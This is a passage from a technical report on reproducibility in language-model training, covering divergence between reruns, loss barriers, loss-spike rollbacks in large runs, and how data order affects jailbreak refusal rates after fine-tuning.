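| Changed top predictions | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Unchanged benchmark answers | 87% | 99% |
| Identical generated passages | 0% | 75% |

These differences barely showed in the loss, which differed by at most 0.06 between branches that started with a loss of four to five. On one benchmark, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy was 56.0% in both branches because as many answers became right as became wrong.

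Small differences can change a model's outputs because many of its predictions are close calls. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the top prediction can change only if some score moves by at least half the gap between the best and the second best. When that gap is tiny, a slight shift can change the prediction, but the loss barely changes because the two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. In generated text, one changed token also alters the context for every later token. A developer who compares only loss curves and benchmark averages may therefore think that a rerun has reproduced the original model when many of its individual outputs have changed.

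### Why some checkpoints are more sensitive

Liu and colleagues designed a score to predict which checkpoints are sensitive by estimating how strongly the next step or so would amplify a small random difference. Across the ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with the separation of the updates after 200 steps. The learning rate and the size of the update correlated with that separation much more strongly, at 0.984 and 0.979.

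This fits the last of the five equations, where the learning rate multiplies everything that feeds back into the weights. The same pattern appeared with two other seeds. The learning rate in the table below is calculated from the experiment's schedule, in which the rate rises for 1,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

| Seed | Checkpoint | Learning rate (share of peak) | Update separation after 200 steps |
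|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 97% | 0.957 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 87% | 0.960 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 38% | 0.236 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 23% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.022 |

The score seems to add little information beyond the learning rate. When Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses, the median difference in separation between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring checkpoints was only 0.003. The score also did not consistently improve predictions for a held-out seed. These results don't cast doubt on the sensitivity itself, which they measured directly by running both branches.

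Their attempt to suppress the growth supports the same reading. In the sensitive periods, they lowered the learning rate, damped m, slowed the adaptation of v and capped the size of the updates. The share of changed top predictions fell from 35.7% to 0.83%. When they chose the periods by gradient size instead of the score, it fell about as far, to 0.76%. Either way the model learned less, with a final loss of 4.03 instead of 3.92. Making reruns more repeatable in this way therefore produces a worse model, whereas deterministic software only slows training somewhat.

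The effects were far smaller in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, which Liu and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps after its pretraining. The same kind of disturbance changed 2.27% of top predictions after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000. About 64% of generated passages were still identical after 1,000 steps, and between 0.5% and 1.3% of benchmark answers had changed. OLMo-1B was larger than the small model, had already had much more training, and had a peak learning rate 40 times lower. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences, but given the results for the small model, the learning rate may account for much of the gap.

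### Loss barriers

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. Many arrangements of a network's weights can produce the same behavior, and training may move the weights a long way among them. Researchers therefore also ask whether two runs have ended in the same region of low loss.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a way to test this. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then mixed the two final sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how well each mixture performed. In terms of the loss L,

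barrier = max over α of [ L(α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂) − α · L(θ₁) − (1 − α) · L(θ₂) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If the mixtures are all about as good as the originals, the barrier is near zero and the models have what is called linear mode connectivity. The 2026 survey *Model Merging* (2026) still treats the barrier as the key measure of how far training noise affects the outcome.

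When Frankle and colleagues split the runs at step 0, mixtures of the larger networks did no better than random guessing. Later splits gave lower barriers, and eventually none. A ResNet-20, a small image classifier, reached this point after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. The barriers were the same in a second version where the copies always trained for the full number of steps after the split, so the result was not due to copies from later splits having less time to separate.

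In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to isolate the effect of a single small disturbance. Their spawn-and-perturb experiment trains a network to step t, copies it, and slightly changes the weights of one copy. Both copies then train deterministically on identical batches, so any later difference between them must result from that change.

Changing a ResNet-20's weights at initialization by 0.01% of their size produced large barriers. Even changing a single weight by much less than ordinary hardware noise was enough. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% produced any.

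Kwok and colleagues tested whether the separated networks differed only in the order of their neurons, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible didn't lower the barriers, although the same method does help with networks that start from different initial weights. The two networks had therefore most likely learned different functions.

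A barrier of zero, however, does not guarantee identical behaviour. Kwok and colleagues found that such networks still differed in their internal representations, and note that they can disagree on individual examples. This matters for a rare failure, because two such models might respond differently to the few prompts that trigger it.

### Is the growth exponential?

If each step multiplied the difference by a constant factor, the growth would be exponential. Kwok and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for plain gradient descent, an optimizer without running averages. Each step then multiplies a small difference by (I − ηH), where I stands for leaving it unchanged, and after t steps

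‖Δθ(t)‖ ≤ ‖Δθ(0)‖ · e^(λt)

where λ depends on the largest growth factor at any step. But this is a ceiling, and in their measurements neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training. The curves for disturbances of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable. If the simple model held throughout, a disturbance ten times larger would have stayed ten times larger.

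The distances Chang and colleagues report at steps 1 and 100 fit exponential growth, but they also fit other curves, such as growth with the step number to the power of 1.94. Growth close to the square of the step number can occur without training amplifying the difference. If the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number during warm-up, and the two runs' updates differ by a constant percentage, the accumulated distance grows about that fast.

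Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of true amplification, because they disturbed the state once and added no further noise. In a separate test, they trained OLMo-1B with a different optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights. A difference of 10⁻⁶ in the training state grew to between 0.024 and 0.072 in three steps, a factor of about 30 to 40 per step. Three more steps at that rate would have taken it into the hundreds. Instead, the growth stopped almost immediately, and after 200 steps the updates differed by only 6% to 9% of their size.

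After 200 steps, the size of the original disturbance had little influence. At one checkpoint, weight disturbances of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ all led to a relative weight distance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on a new task, disturbances of 0.001% and 1% led to final distances of 39.4 and 40.4.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The difference can grow very fast while it is tiny, but effects that the linear equations leave out soon limit the growth. After that, the difference grows slowly or not at all. Kwok and colleagues looked at whole training runs, in which a fast phase of a few dozen steps would hardly be visible.

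At a growth rate of 9.4% per step, making the initial difference a thousand times smaller would delay the separation by only about 77 steps. Teams that hope to repeat a run therefore gain little from more precise arithmetic unless it makes the replay exact.

### Are later checkpoints more stable?

Within a single run, later checkpoints were usually more stable. The falling learning rate can't be the only reason, because Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 became stable by step 2,000 and its learning rate stayed constant until step 32,000. The network itself must have changed in those first 2,000 steps so that different data orders no longer led it to different regions.

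In Liu and colleagues' language model, by contrast, the learning rate predicted the separation almost perfectly. But the two studies measure different things. Two branches can move far apart in their weights, and even change many predictions, without a barrier between them. The ResNet-50 branches that ended about 40 apart had barriers that rounded to 0.00. An early period may determine which region a run ends up in, while the learning rate determines how far apart two branches move within it. This would reconcile the results, but it is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers.

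The learning rate also gives a reason to expect exceptions. It rises during warm-up, so a checkpoint from the middle of warm-up may be less sensitive than one from just after it. Restarting the schedule from a late checkpoint would raise the learning rate again and could remove much of the stability the run had gained.

The clearest exceptions come from fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues took versions of the language model BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each on several tasks. On two of the tasks, answering questions and judging whether one sentence implies another, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B on maths problems also became less stable with more pretraining in some cases. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model brittle when the task changes, but they didn't test this explanation.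 These experiments are more relevant to a team that returns to a base model and repeats its post-training than to one that resumes the same stage with the same kind of data.

### From small models to a large run resumed midway

Much of the strongest evidence for rapid separation comes from runs that began with random weights, which differ from resumed runs in several ways. The network has not yet settled into any region of weight space, and AdamW's running averages are empty, so even a tiny gradient produces a nearly full-sized first step. If the gradient is so close to zero that rounding flips its sign, the weight moves in opposite directions in the two runs. Once the averages have built up over many steps, the same rounding error would change the step only slightly.

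Chang and colleagues' post-training experiments give a rough idea of how much difference a later start makes. They post-trained one finished base model twice with identical seeds, and the two results were 6.40 apart (here as a plain distance, not divided by the size of the weights). Changing the post-training seed gave a distance of 34.3. The distance between the identical-seed runs was therefore 19% of that, even though the fine-tuning stage alone took about 13,000 steps. When they kept the seeds identical but changed how the GPUs divided up the sums, the distance averaged 8.97, or 26% of the new-seed distance.

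The percentages understate the contrast with pretraining, where the figure was 86% after 2,500 steps, because all the post-trained models started from the same base and even those with different seeds stayed fairly close together. But the percentage varies between late starts. In a test on another model that repeated only the last stage of post-training, runs with identical seeds were 1.67 apart and runs with new seeds were about 3.05 apart, a ratio of 55%.

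Experiments on small models probably overestimate how much large models' predictions vary between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. Early in training, the predictions became more alike and then moved apart. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for common words and function words than for rare words and content words. An average over all tokens can therefore hide disagreement on the unusual text where some failures occur.

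The experiments that disturbed or repeated a training run all used models with at most about 1.5 billion weights, and none repeated a large pretraining run from its middle. The closest available evidence is from OLMo-1B, where about 2% of top predictions and a third of generated passages changed. A real run resumed midway would probably have a higher learning rate, which suggests larger differences, and many more weights, which may suggest smaller ones. The size of the difference also depends on how far back the team rewinds. If it goes back 100 steps late in training, the new branch will probably stay close to the old one over those steps, but won't match it exactly. If it goes back to the first few hundred steps, the new model's weights will probably differ from the original's about as much as if it had been trained from a new seed.

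## Loss spikes: whether the same batches cause the same spike

Loss spikes offer some of the best evidence on whether a failure returns, because many teams have resumed training after one. The usual response, returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches, goes back to Google's work on PaLM in 2022. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that Google's engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data from just before and during the spike. The spike did not return. There was also no spike when the engineers later trained the model on the skipped data.

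Those batches did not cause a spike the second time, so they were not sufficient on their own. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the batches must have interacted with the state of the run when the spike occurred.

The test doesn't show that skipping the 300 batches prevented the spike. Each later batch was used 300 steps earlier, so the restarted run trained on different data at every step from then on, perhaps with different rounding too. The test lacked a comparison run from the same checkpoint without skipping any batches.

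### Replaying the same steps

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence ended up making this comparison many times while training a model with 375 billion weights. A monitoring program checked the loss every half hour. If the loss had stayed high for ten consecutive steps and risen far enough, the program sent the run back to the last checkpoint before the spike. Checkpoints were about 250 steps apart.

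A plain rerun can bring a loss spike back at almost the same step. In one run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and training resumed from step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Presumably they all went through the same batches. The estimated recurrence probability r is about 83%, and at least 42% at the 95% confidence level if the attempts were independent.

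The engineers then went back further, to step 196,000, and the run passed step 199,538 without a spike. So did four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably using the new branch's checkpoint. If the batches were the same throughout, they caused a spike in one training state but not in another that had diverged from it over 3,500 steps. This supports the PaLM result without the complication of skipped data. It also suggests that r was lower from step 196,000 than from the old checkpoint at step 199,500, though one run without a spike isn't enough to estimate by how much.

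The loss then spiked at later steps, near 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520, where the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The model evidently remained prone to spikes for about a thousand steps, even though the engineers could avoid each one. They deliberately let the monitor keep retrying, because repeated failures at one step are a sign that the checkpoint itself may be the problem.

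An earlier spike in the same run was easier to deal with. It began at step 84,114, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch trained normally through the same steps.

The team's smaller models provide another test of whether particular batches cause spikes. It trained them in pairs, giving both models in a pair the same batch at every step:

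| Model | Same batches as | Peak learning rate | Spikes in the final run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32B | 0.0003 | 403 | 43 |
| 32B | 7B | 0.00015 | 100 | 13 |
| 3.7B | 36B | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 |
| 36B | 3.7B | 0.0004 | 30 | 5 |

Even if every spike in the 32B model coincided with one in the 7B model, about three quarters of the 7B model's spikes would have happened at steps where the 32B model trained normally on the same text. For the other pair, the figure is about 85%. The models differ in size and design, and one pair also differs in learning rate, so these numbers don't show why one model spiked more than the other. They do show that most spikes don't come from batches that would cause a spike in every model.

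### How the optimizer can produce a spike

One common explanation of how the data and the training state combine involves v, AdamW's running average of squared gradients. The optimizer divides by √v so that its steps stay about the same size whatever the scale of the gradients. But v responds slowly, and this can lead to a spike as follows:

1. A weight's gradients stay small for a long time, so v becomes small.
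2. The gradients suddenly grow, because of an unusual batch or because the weights have moved to a steeper part of the loss surface.
3. The average gradient m rises within a few steps, while v still mostly reflects the old, small gradients.
4. The update u, which is roughly m/√v, becomes too large, and the weight moves too far.
5. If this happens to many weights at once, the model's predictions get much worse and the loss jumps. The gradients may then grow further.
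6. Eventually v catches up and the steps shrink, which may allow the loss to recover.

Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.001, then rises to 0.1 and stays there. With β₂ at 0.999, u grows to about 6.6 by the twelfth step, much as it does in a resumed run that has lost its averages. With β₂ at 0.95, u first falls to 0.49 and never rises above about 1.1, because v adjusts almost as fast as m.

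In fact, late in training no sequence of gradients can push u above a fixed limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|u| ≤ (1 − β₁) / √[(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁²/β₂)]

With β₁ at 0.9, the limit on u is 7.3 when β₂ is 0.999 but only 1.17 when β₂ is 0.95. The 375-billion-weight model and the four models that Molybog and colleagues trained all used 0.95. A slow v can't have made u several times larger than 1 in these runs, so the explanation needs another element.

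Molybog and colleagues propose an explanation for loss spikes. In healthy training, a weight's gradients at successive steps are nearly independent, so they partly cancel in m, Adam's running average of the gradients. If their signs are random and their sizes equal, u, the weight's update before scaling by the learning rate, typically has a size of about 0.23. When successive gradients become correlated, they stop cancelling and u moves towards +1 or −1. If this happens across the network, the whole update becomes about four times as large, even though no single u is unusual. According to their theory, the update can then be almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss.

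The researchers studied models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights. The two smallest showed no explosive divergence, the 65-billion-weight model was moderately unstable, and the largest spiked prominently. Their chips, code and data all differed from Google's, so PaLM's spikes were probably not due to something peculiar to Google's setup. The loss recovered from most of the largest model's spikes within about a dozen steps without any skipped batches. A team that always restarts and skips batches may therefore credit the procedure with some recoveries that would have happened anyway.

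An update of ordinary size can be too large where the loss surface curves sharply. In a valley with constant curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηh) at every step. If ηh is greater than 2, each step crosses the valley and lands farther from the minimum than it started.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has only two weights. At a learning rate of 0.95, the limit on the curvature is 2.11. When the model starts at a point above this limit, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The spike moves the model to a flatter region, where the loss recovers and the model settles at a curvature of 2.01. The example has no batches, and every replay at the same learning rate would spike. It is not known whether the spikes in large pretraining runs have this cause.

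Observations of real runs support the idea that loss spikes start with a large update. While training a model with 32 billion weights, engineers at Marin, a project that develops language models in public, saw unusually large updates before every spike. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) stopped spiking after their developers lowered β₂, as the slow-v explanation predicts. But the developers also moved the layers that rescale the network's internal signals, so it isn't clear which change helped.

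### K2-65B and Marin 32B

LLM360, an open project, trained an earlier model, K2, with 65 billion weights. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's loss spikes into benign and malignant. Most spikes came with very large gradients, which the training software scaled down to a fixed maximum, so the weights changed little and the run recovered. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, and at some of those steps the gradients were small enough that the software did not scale them down. These long spikes made the model's test results worse.

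The run had two major malignant spikes. According to LLM360, the first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, or roughly 130 billion tokens (the run's 360 checkpoints were spread over 1.4 trillion tokens). The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. A second spike began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about eight checkpoints, and the team rolled back again.

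The first restart therefore fixed the spike it targeted. The second spike came about 100 billion tokens later, so it was probably a separate event rather than a delayed return of the first. It is impossible to tell whether the second spike would have happened without the restart, because the original branch was still in its first spike at that point.

Restarts were not enough to stop the spikes in Marin's 32-billion-weight model, which spiked more often than the project's earlier 8-billion-weight model. At about step 56,400, the engineers lowered the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the gradient's usual size. At about step 72,200, they began to limit any update more than two standard deviations larger than the recent average. They also tried skipping such updates. These measures may have made the spikes smaller but did not stop them. The engineers accidentally switched off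 the limit on updates between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the problem worse.

Then came what Marin calls the "Bad Spike". It was small, but afterwards the loss did not return to its previous level. Skipping the problematic step did not solve the problem, so the engineers tried larger changes from the checkpoint at step 80,000:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the optimizer's state using records from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
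| Replace AdamW with the optimizer Muon | A slightly later spike, after which the loss kept rising |
| Add QK-Norm to attention | No more spikes |

Attention scores normally grow with the size of the query and key vectors. If the scores become extreme, small changes in the weights can have a large effect on the output. QK-Norm keeps the scores within bounds by rescaling the queries and keys before attention compares them.

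The engineers kept the trained weights and the optimizer's state, added the new operation, and again raised the learning rate from near zero over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first but caught up after 6.5 to 10 billion tokens, or about 200 to 300 steps. The model then trained without a spike for the rest of the first 80,000 steps after the change.

This was probably not luck, since other restarts from the same checkpoint had failed within a few thousand steps. Marin concludes that the problem lay in attention rather than in the optimizer's state. Muon's failure fits that conclusion, although the engineers had not tuned it properly. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) also attributes the recovery to the change in architecture. But the earlier 8-billion-weight model and a trial run with 70 billion weights were both stable without QK-Norm, so leaving it out does not always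 cause spikes.

### Failures that persist across restarts

The Marin run spiked repeatedly until the engineers changed the model itself. Smaller experiments can test this kind of failure more systematically. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights at unusually high learning rates to cause spikes.

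In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used software that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. New spikes followed a few steps later. This is close to an automatic version of PaLM's procedure, but its much shorter rewind may explain part of the difference in outcome. They conclude that the batches only set off an instability already present in the weights and the optimizer's state.

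They then changed the network's normalization layers to let the model learn how strongly each one scales its output. All five seeds produced spikes without this change, and none did with it. The recipe mattered far more than the seed. In another configuration, however, one seed spiked and another did not, so chance can still decide the outcome when a recipe is close to the edge of stability.

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which training looks healthy for a long time before the loss starts to rise and never recovers. It begins in the output layer, which gives each possible next token a score. AdamW's rescaling gradually shifts all the scores in the same direction. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so the shift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format BF16 can represent only even numbers. After a shift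 of 500, for example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 become 501.2 and 500.4, which BF16 rounds to 502 and 500, increasing the difference between them from 0.8 to 2.

To test this explanation, they trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, using five seeds. Models that both stored and computed the output layer in BF16 failed first, followed by those that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in BF16. With 32-bit numbers throughout, the output layer stayed stable for every seed. Returning to a checkpoint from shortly before the failure would presumably just repeat the last part of the drift. Skipping batches would not help much, since the drift builds up over the whole run.

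*DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar limit in a much larger model, where simple rollbacks restored training temporarily but did not prevent further spikes. In this mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router chooses the subnetworks for each token. After a spike, the system now rolls back a short distance and temporarily updates the router out of step with the rest of the network before returning to normal training. DeepSeek's engineers also limited the size of certain internal signals throughout the run.

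### When the data cause the jump

The data can still be the main cause of a rise in the loss. Near step 190,000, the training loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model suddenly shifted to a new level and stayed there, while its loss on held-out text did not change. The shift came from a change in the training text, not from instability in the model.

Marin traced the shift to the way its software shuffled the data. The software chose each passage by jumping a fixed distance through the dataset, wrapping around at the end. This visits every passage exactly once, but some jump lengths put related passages close together. The engineers went back to step 160,000, switched to a more thorough shuffle and replaced some of the mathematical text. The shift did not recur. If they had resumed with the same shuffle and data, it almost certainly would have, because it depended on the text rather than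 on a fragile training state.

The influence of particular text on true spikes is harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues examined the worst predictions at the peak of one spike. In one passage, the word "Commandery" was split in two, and the model had to predict "ery" after "Command". It gave "ible" a much higher probability, and the loss on that one token was 610, whereas the loss for a whole batch is usually in single digits. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced it to 12.7. This passage came from the test data, so training on it can't have caused the spike, but it shows that during a spike a model can fail badly on some text while doing much better on text that differs by a single token.

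In another run, they left the tokens with the highest loss out of the training signal. Ignoring just 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model also learned less well, probably because some of those tokens were merely difficult rather than bad. The chemistry models' developers could not trace the spikes in their runs to any particular training example.

### How teams respond to spikes now

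Large runs still need many rollbacks. The 375-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon* trained for 450,000 steps, and its engineers rolled back 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, by up to 4,217 steps. A spike preceded 35 of these rollbacks. Training resumed from the latest checkpoint many more times. In the first phase of training, 69% of spikes occurred on branches that the team later discarded, although this figure counts a spike again each time a replay reproduces it.

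Restarting after every spike would waste computing time, so some teams restart only when the loss stays high. *K2-V2* (2025) describes two thresholds that the same university's team used for its previous model. The team restarted only if every loss value in a recent window exceeded the lower threshold and at least one exceeded the higher, so a spike that recovered within a few steps did not trigger a restart.

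*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a gentler response, used in training a Chinese model with about 300 billion weights. When the training system detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate for the affected step. The developers say this reduced the harm from spikes. Like the PaLM engineers, they assume that the same text will usually be harmless once the state of the run has changed.

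Others modify the optimizer so that one bad gradient has less influence. In the example with β₂ at 0.999, a single gradient of 0.1 among gradients of 0.001 has almost disappeared from m after a few dozen steps. But v remains inflated, and the weight moves at less than half its normal speed for roughly the next thousand steps. The existing remedies that Chen and colleagues list include a spike-aware version of Adam that resets the running averages. They propose using a simpler optimizer, which does not divide by √v, for the output layer only. This prevented the slow failure in their small models, but they have not yet tested it on large models at ordinary learning rates. A penalty on large output scores, introduced by PaLM's developers, also prevented the failure in the small models.

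The learning-rate schedule may also affect when spikes occur. In *K2-Horizon*, the smallest model's learning rate fell during training, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, 43% to 67% of spikes came that early. A run with a constant learning rate may therefore still spike after resuming from a late checkpoint.

Gradients also don't help much in choosing how far to go back. The K2-Horizon team found that unusually large gradients predicted a spike only within the last ten steps before it began, and even these may have been part of the spike. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably predict it. A checkpoint can therefore look healthy by this measure and still lead to a spike in most reruns, as the one at step 199,500 did.

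## Changing the data order or the hyperparameters

A team that resumes from a checkpoint usually changes something to get a different result. Some changes, such as reshuffling the same text, only give the run another random draw from the same range of possible models. Others, such as a different mixture of text, a lower learning rate or a longer run, change the range itself.

Suppose a failure appears under 40% of shuffles of the remaining data. A team that reshuffles once has a 60% chance of avoiding it, but the next run with the same recipe will again have a 40% chance of failing. A better mixture of text might lower that chance to 5%. One rerun without the failure hardly shows whether the recipe has improved, since that result has a 60% chance of happening after a reshuffle alone and a 95% chance with the better mixture.

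Both kinds of difference were large in a test by Chang and colleagues. They gave 150 models, each with a billion weights, 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. The models came from 25 training corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus and two separate rounds of post-training per pretraining run. The corpus explained 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the post-training examples 19%. Comparing two corpora using one model from each gave the opposite ranking from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A team that judges a new data mixture by one run before the change and one after it can get the ranking wrong in the same way.

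### New batches at every step

Unlike a one-time disturbance to the weights, a new batch order changes every later step. Liu and colleagues write the total difference, to a first approximation, as

Δx(t+K) ≈ Φ(t, K) · Δx(t) + Σ Φ(t+j+1, K−j−1) · d(t+j)

where the sum runs over j from 0 to K−1. Φ(t, K) is the combined effect of K steps, starting at step t, on a small difference in the training state x. The term d(t+j) is the difference that the new batch makes to step t+j. For a one-time disturbance, every d is zero and only the first term remains. For a new order from the same checkpoint, Δx(t) is zero and the whole difference comes from the sum. Rounding also contributes a d at every step, but a far smaller one.

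In their small language model, after 200 steps, the updates of two branches with different batch orders differed by about 1.43 times the size of an update. When the weights were slightly disturbed instead, the average difference was 0.505. Unrelated updates differ by about 1.41, so the reordered branches were taking unrelated steps. This was true at every checkpoint, including those where a small disturbance hardly grew.

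The distance between updates exaggerates the difference between the models, though. Two identical models would also take quite different steps if one trained on a news article and the other on computer code. Predictions on the same test text are a better measure, and Liu and colleagues compared them in OLMo-1B, using Muon for most of the weights:

| Checkpoint | Changed top predictions: new batches | Changed top predictions: small disturbance | Identical generated passages: new batches | Identical generated passages: small disturbance |
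|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250 | 13.3% | 1.1–1.4% | 3.1% | 50–66% |
| Step 1,000 | 8.7% | 1.4–1.9% | 3.1% | 44–75% |
| Step 2,000 | 3.0% | 1.1–1.4% | 12.5% | 28–47% |

The updates were about 1.39 apart in all three cases with new batches, but the share of changed predictions fell by more than three quarters from the first checkpoint to the last. The distance between the weights fell by a factor of nine, presumably because the learning rate was falling.

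The small model's held-out loss differed by about 0.5 between branches with different data orders, compared with at most 0.06 after small disturbances. This gap is hard to explain, because Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs also used different orders and their held-out losses differed by only about 0.01 for most of training. Reshuffling alone would not normally change the loss by 0.5, so something else about the comparison may have contributed.

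These short tests also can't separate the effect of data order from the effect of content, because after 200 reshuffled steps the two branches have trained on different passages. If both continue to the end of the same dataset, they will have trained on the same text in different orders, and the difference due to content should shrink.

### Keeping only the initial weights or only the order

Chang and colleagues tested how much a shared data order matters over a whole pretraining run. They took two published runs on the same corpus and trained two new ones, pairing each published run's initial weights with the other's data order. They post-trained each of the four base models with four different shuffles. They then paired models from different pretraining runs and correlated their failure rates across jailbreaks, correcting for sampling noise.

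The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The 95% intervals for the effect of sharing either the weights or the order ran from about −0.008 to +0.006, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues left out one pretraining run at a time, the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05. With only four runs, they could easily have missed an effect of a few hundredths.

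Sharing both helped slightly. In a related comparison, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds, 0.844 between runs with the same seed, and 0.985 between two models built from the same pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures. This fits the rapid growth of rounding differences early in training. After the first few hundred steps, two runs with the same data order feed the same batches to models that have already diverged.

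If a team restarts pretraining from the beginning, repeating the seed gives a result nearly as independent of the first run as changing it does. The choice matters more from a late checkpoint, because rounding differences alone may leave the branches close together, while a new data order moves them farther apart. If a team starts ten late branches with the same order and all ten fail, the failures are evidence about that order. To estimate how often the recipe fails across different orders, the team should shuffle the data differently for each branch.

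Reshuffling only the post-training data gives a much narrower range. The 0.985 correlation comes from models that differed only in the order of their post-training examples and the noise in those stages. A team that keeps the base model and reshuffles the fine-tuning data should expect mostly the same jailbreaks to work, though the overall failure rate may change somewhat.

### When particular text comes last

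Deliberately changing the order of the training text can shift the range of outcomes even when the text itself stays the same. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens and trained six branches for another 500 million, about 1% of the earlier total. Each branch got a different kind of text: two varieties of web pages, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic lessons. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

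All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Some of these examples were refusals. The branches next went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The DPO data was meant to train general helpfulness, so any loss of refusals was a side effect.

After fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the branch that had ended on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the safety branch. Testing the models just before DPO would not have shown this difference. Similarly, in a rerun, a failure that seems to have gone after one stage of training may reappear after the next.

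Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusals fell by 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 points when it came first. The amount of safety text can't explain this gap, because it was the same in both branches. Explicit refusals in the safety text don't explain its protective effect either, since the writing about AI behavior contained more of them and gave no consistent benefit.

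The three seeds behind these averages varied only the stages after pretraining, so part of the difference between any two branches may be random variation between pretraining runs. But the difference in training text is probably the main cause. In a second model, Pythia-1B, DPO lowered refusals by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 points after safety text. A lower learning rate during DPO reduced the loss of refusals in both OLMo branches, but a gap between them remained.

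The last 500 million tokens have less influence the more training comes before them. The safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 points at 504 billion and 0.5 points at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage was smaller than its standard deviation of 4.5. The OLMo safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so the benefit was partly indiscriminate.

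### Whether late data count more

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining, on the assumption that recent text has the most influence. AdamW's equations show why this is only partly right. Weight decay shrinks everything the model has accumulated by a factor of (1 − η · λ) at each step, so the final weights are a sum of all the updates, in which update i counts in proportion to

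c(i) = η(i) · λ · ∏ (1 − η(j) · λ)

with the product taken over all later steps j. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, an update shrinks to 37% of its original contribution after about 33,000 steps, which favours late data. But the first factor, η(i), favours data from before the learning rate fell.

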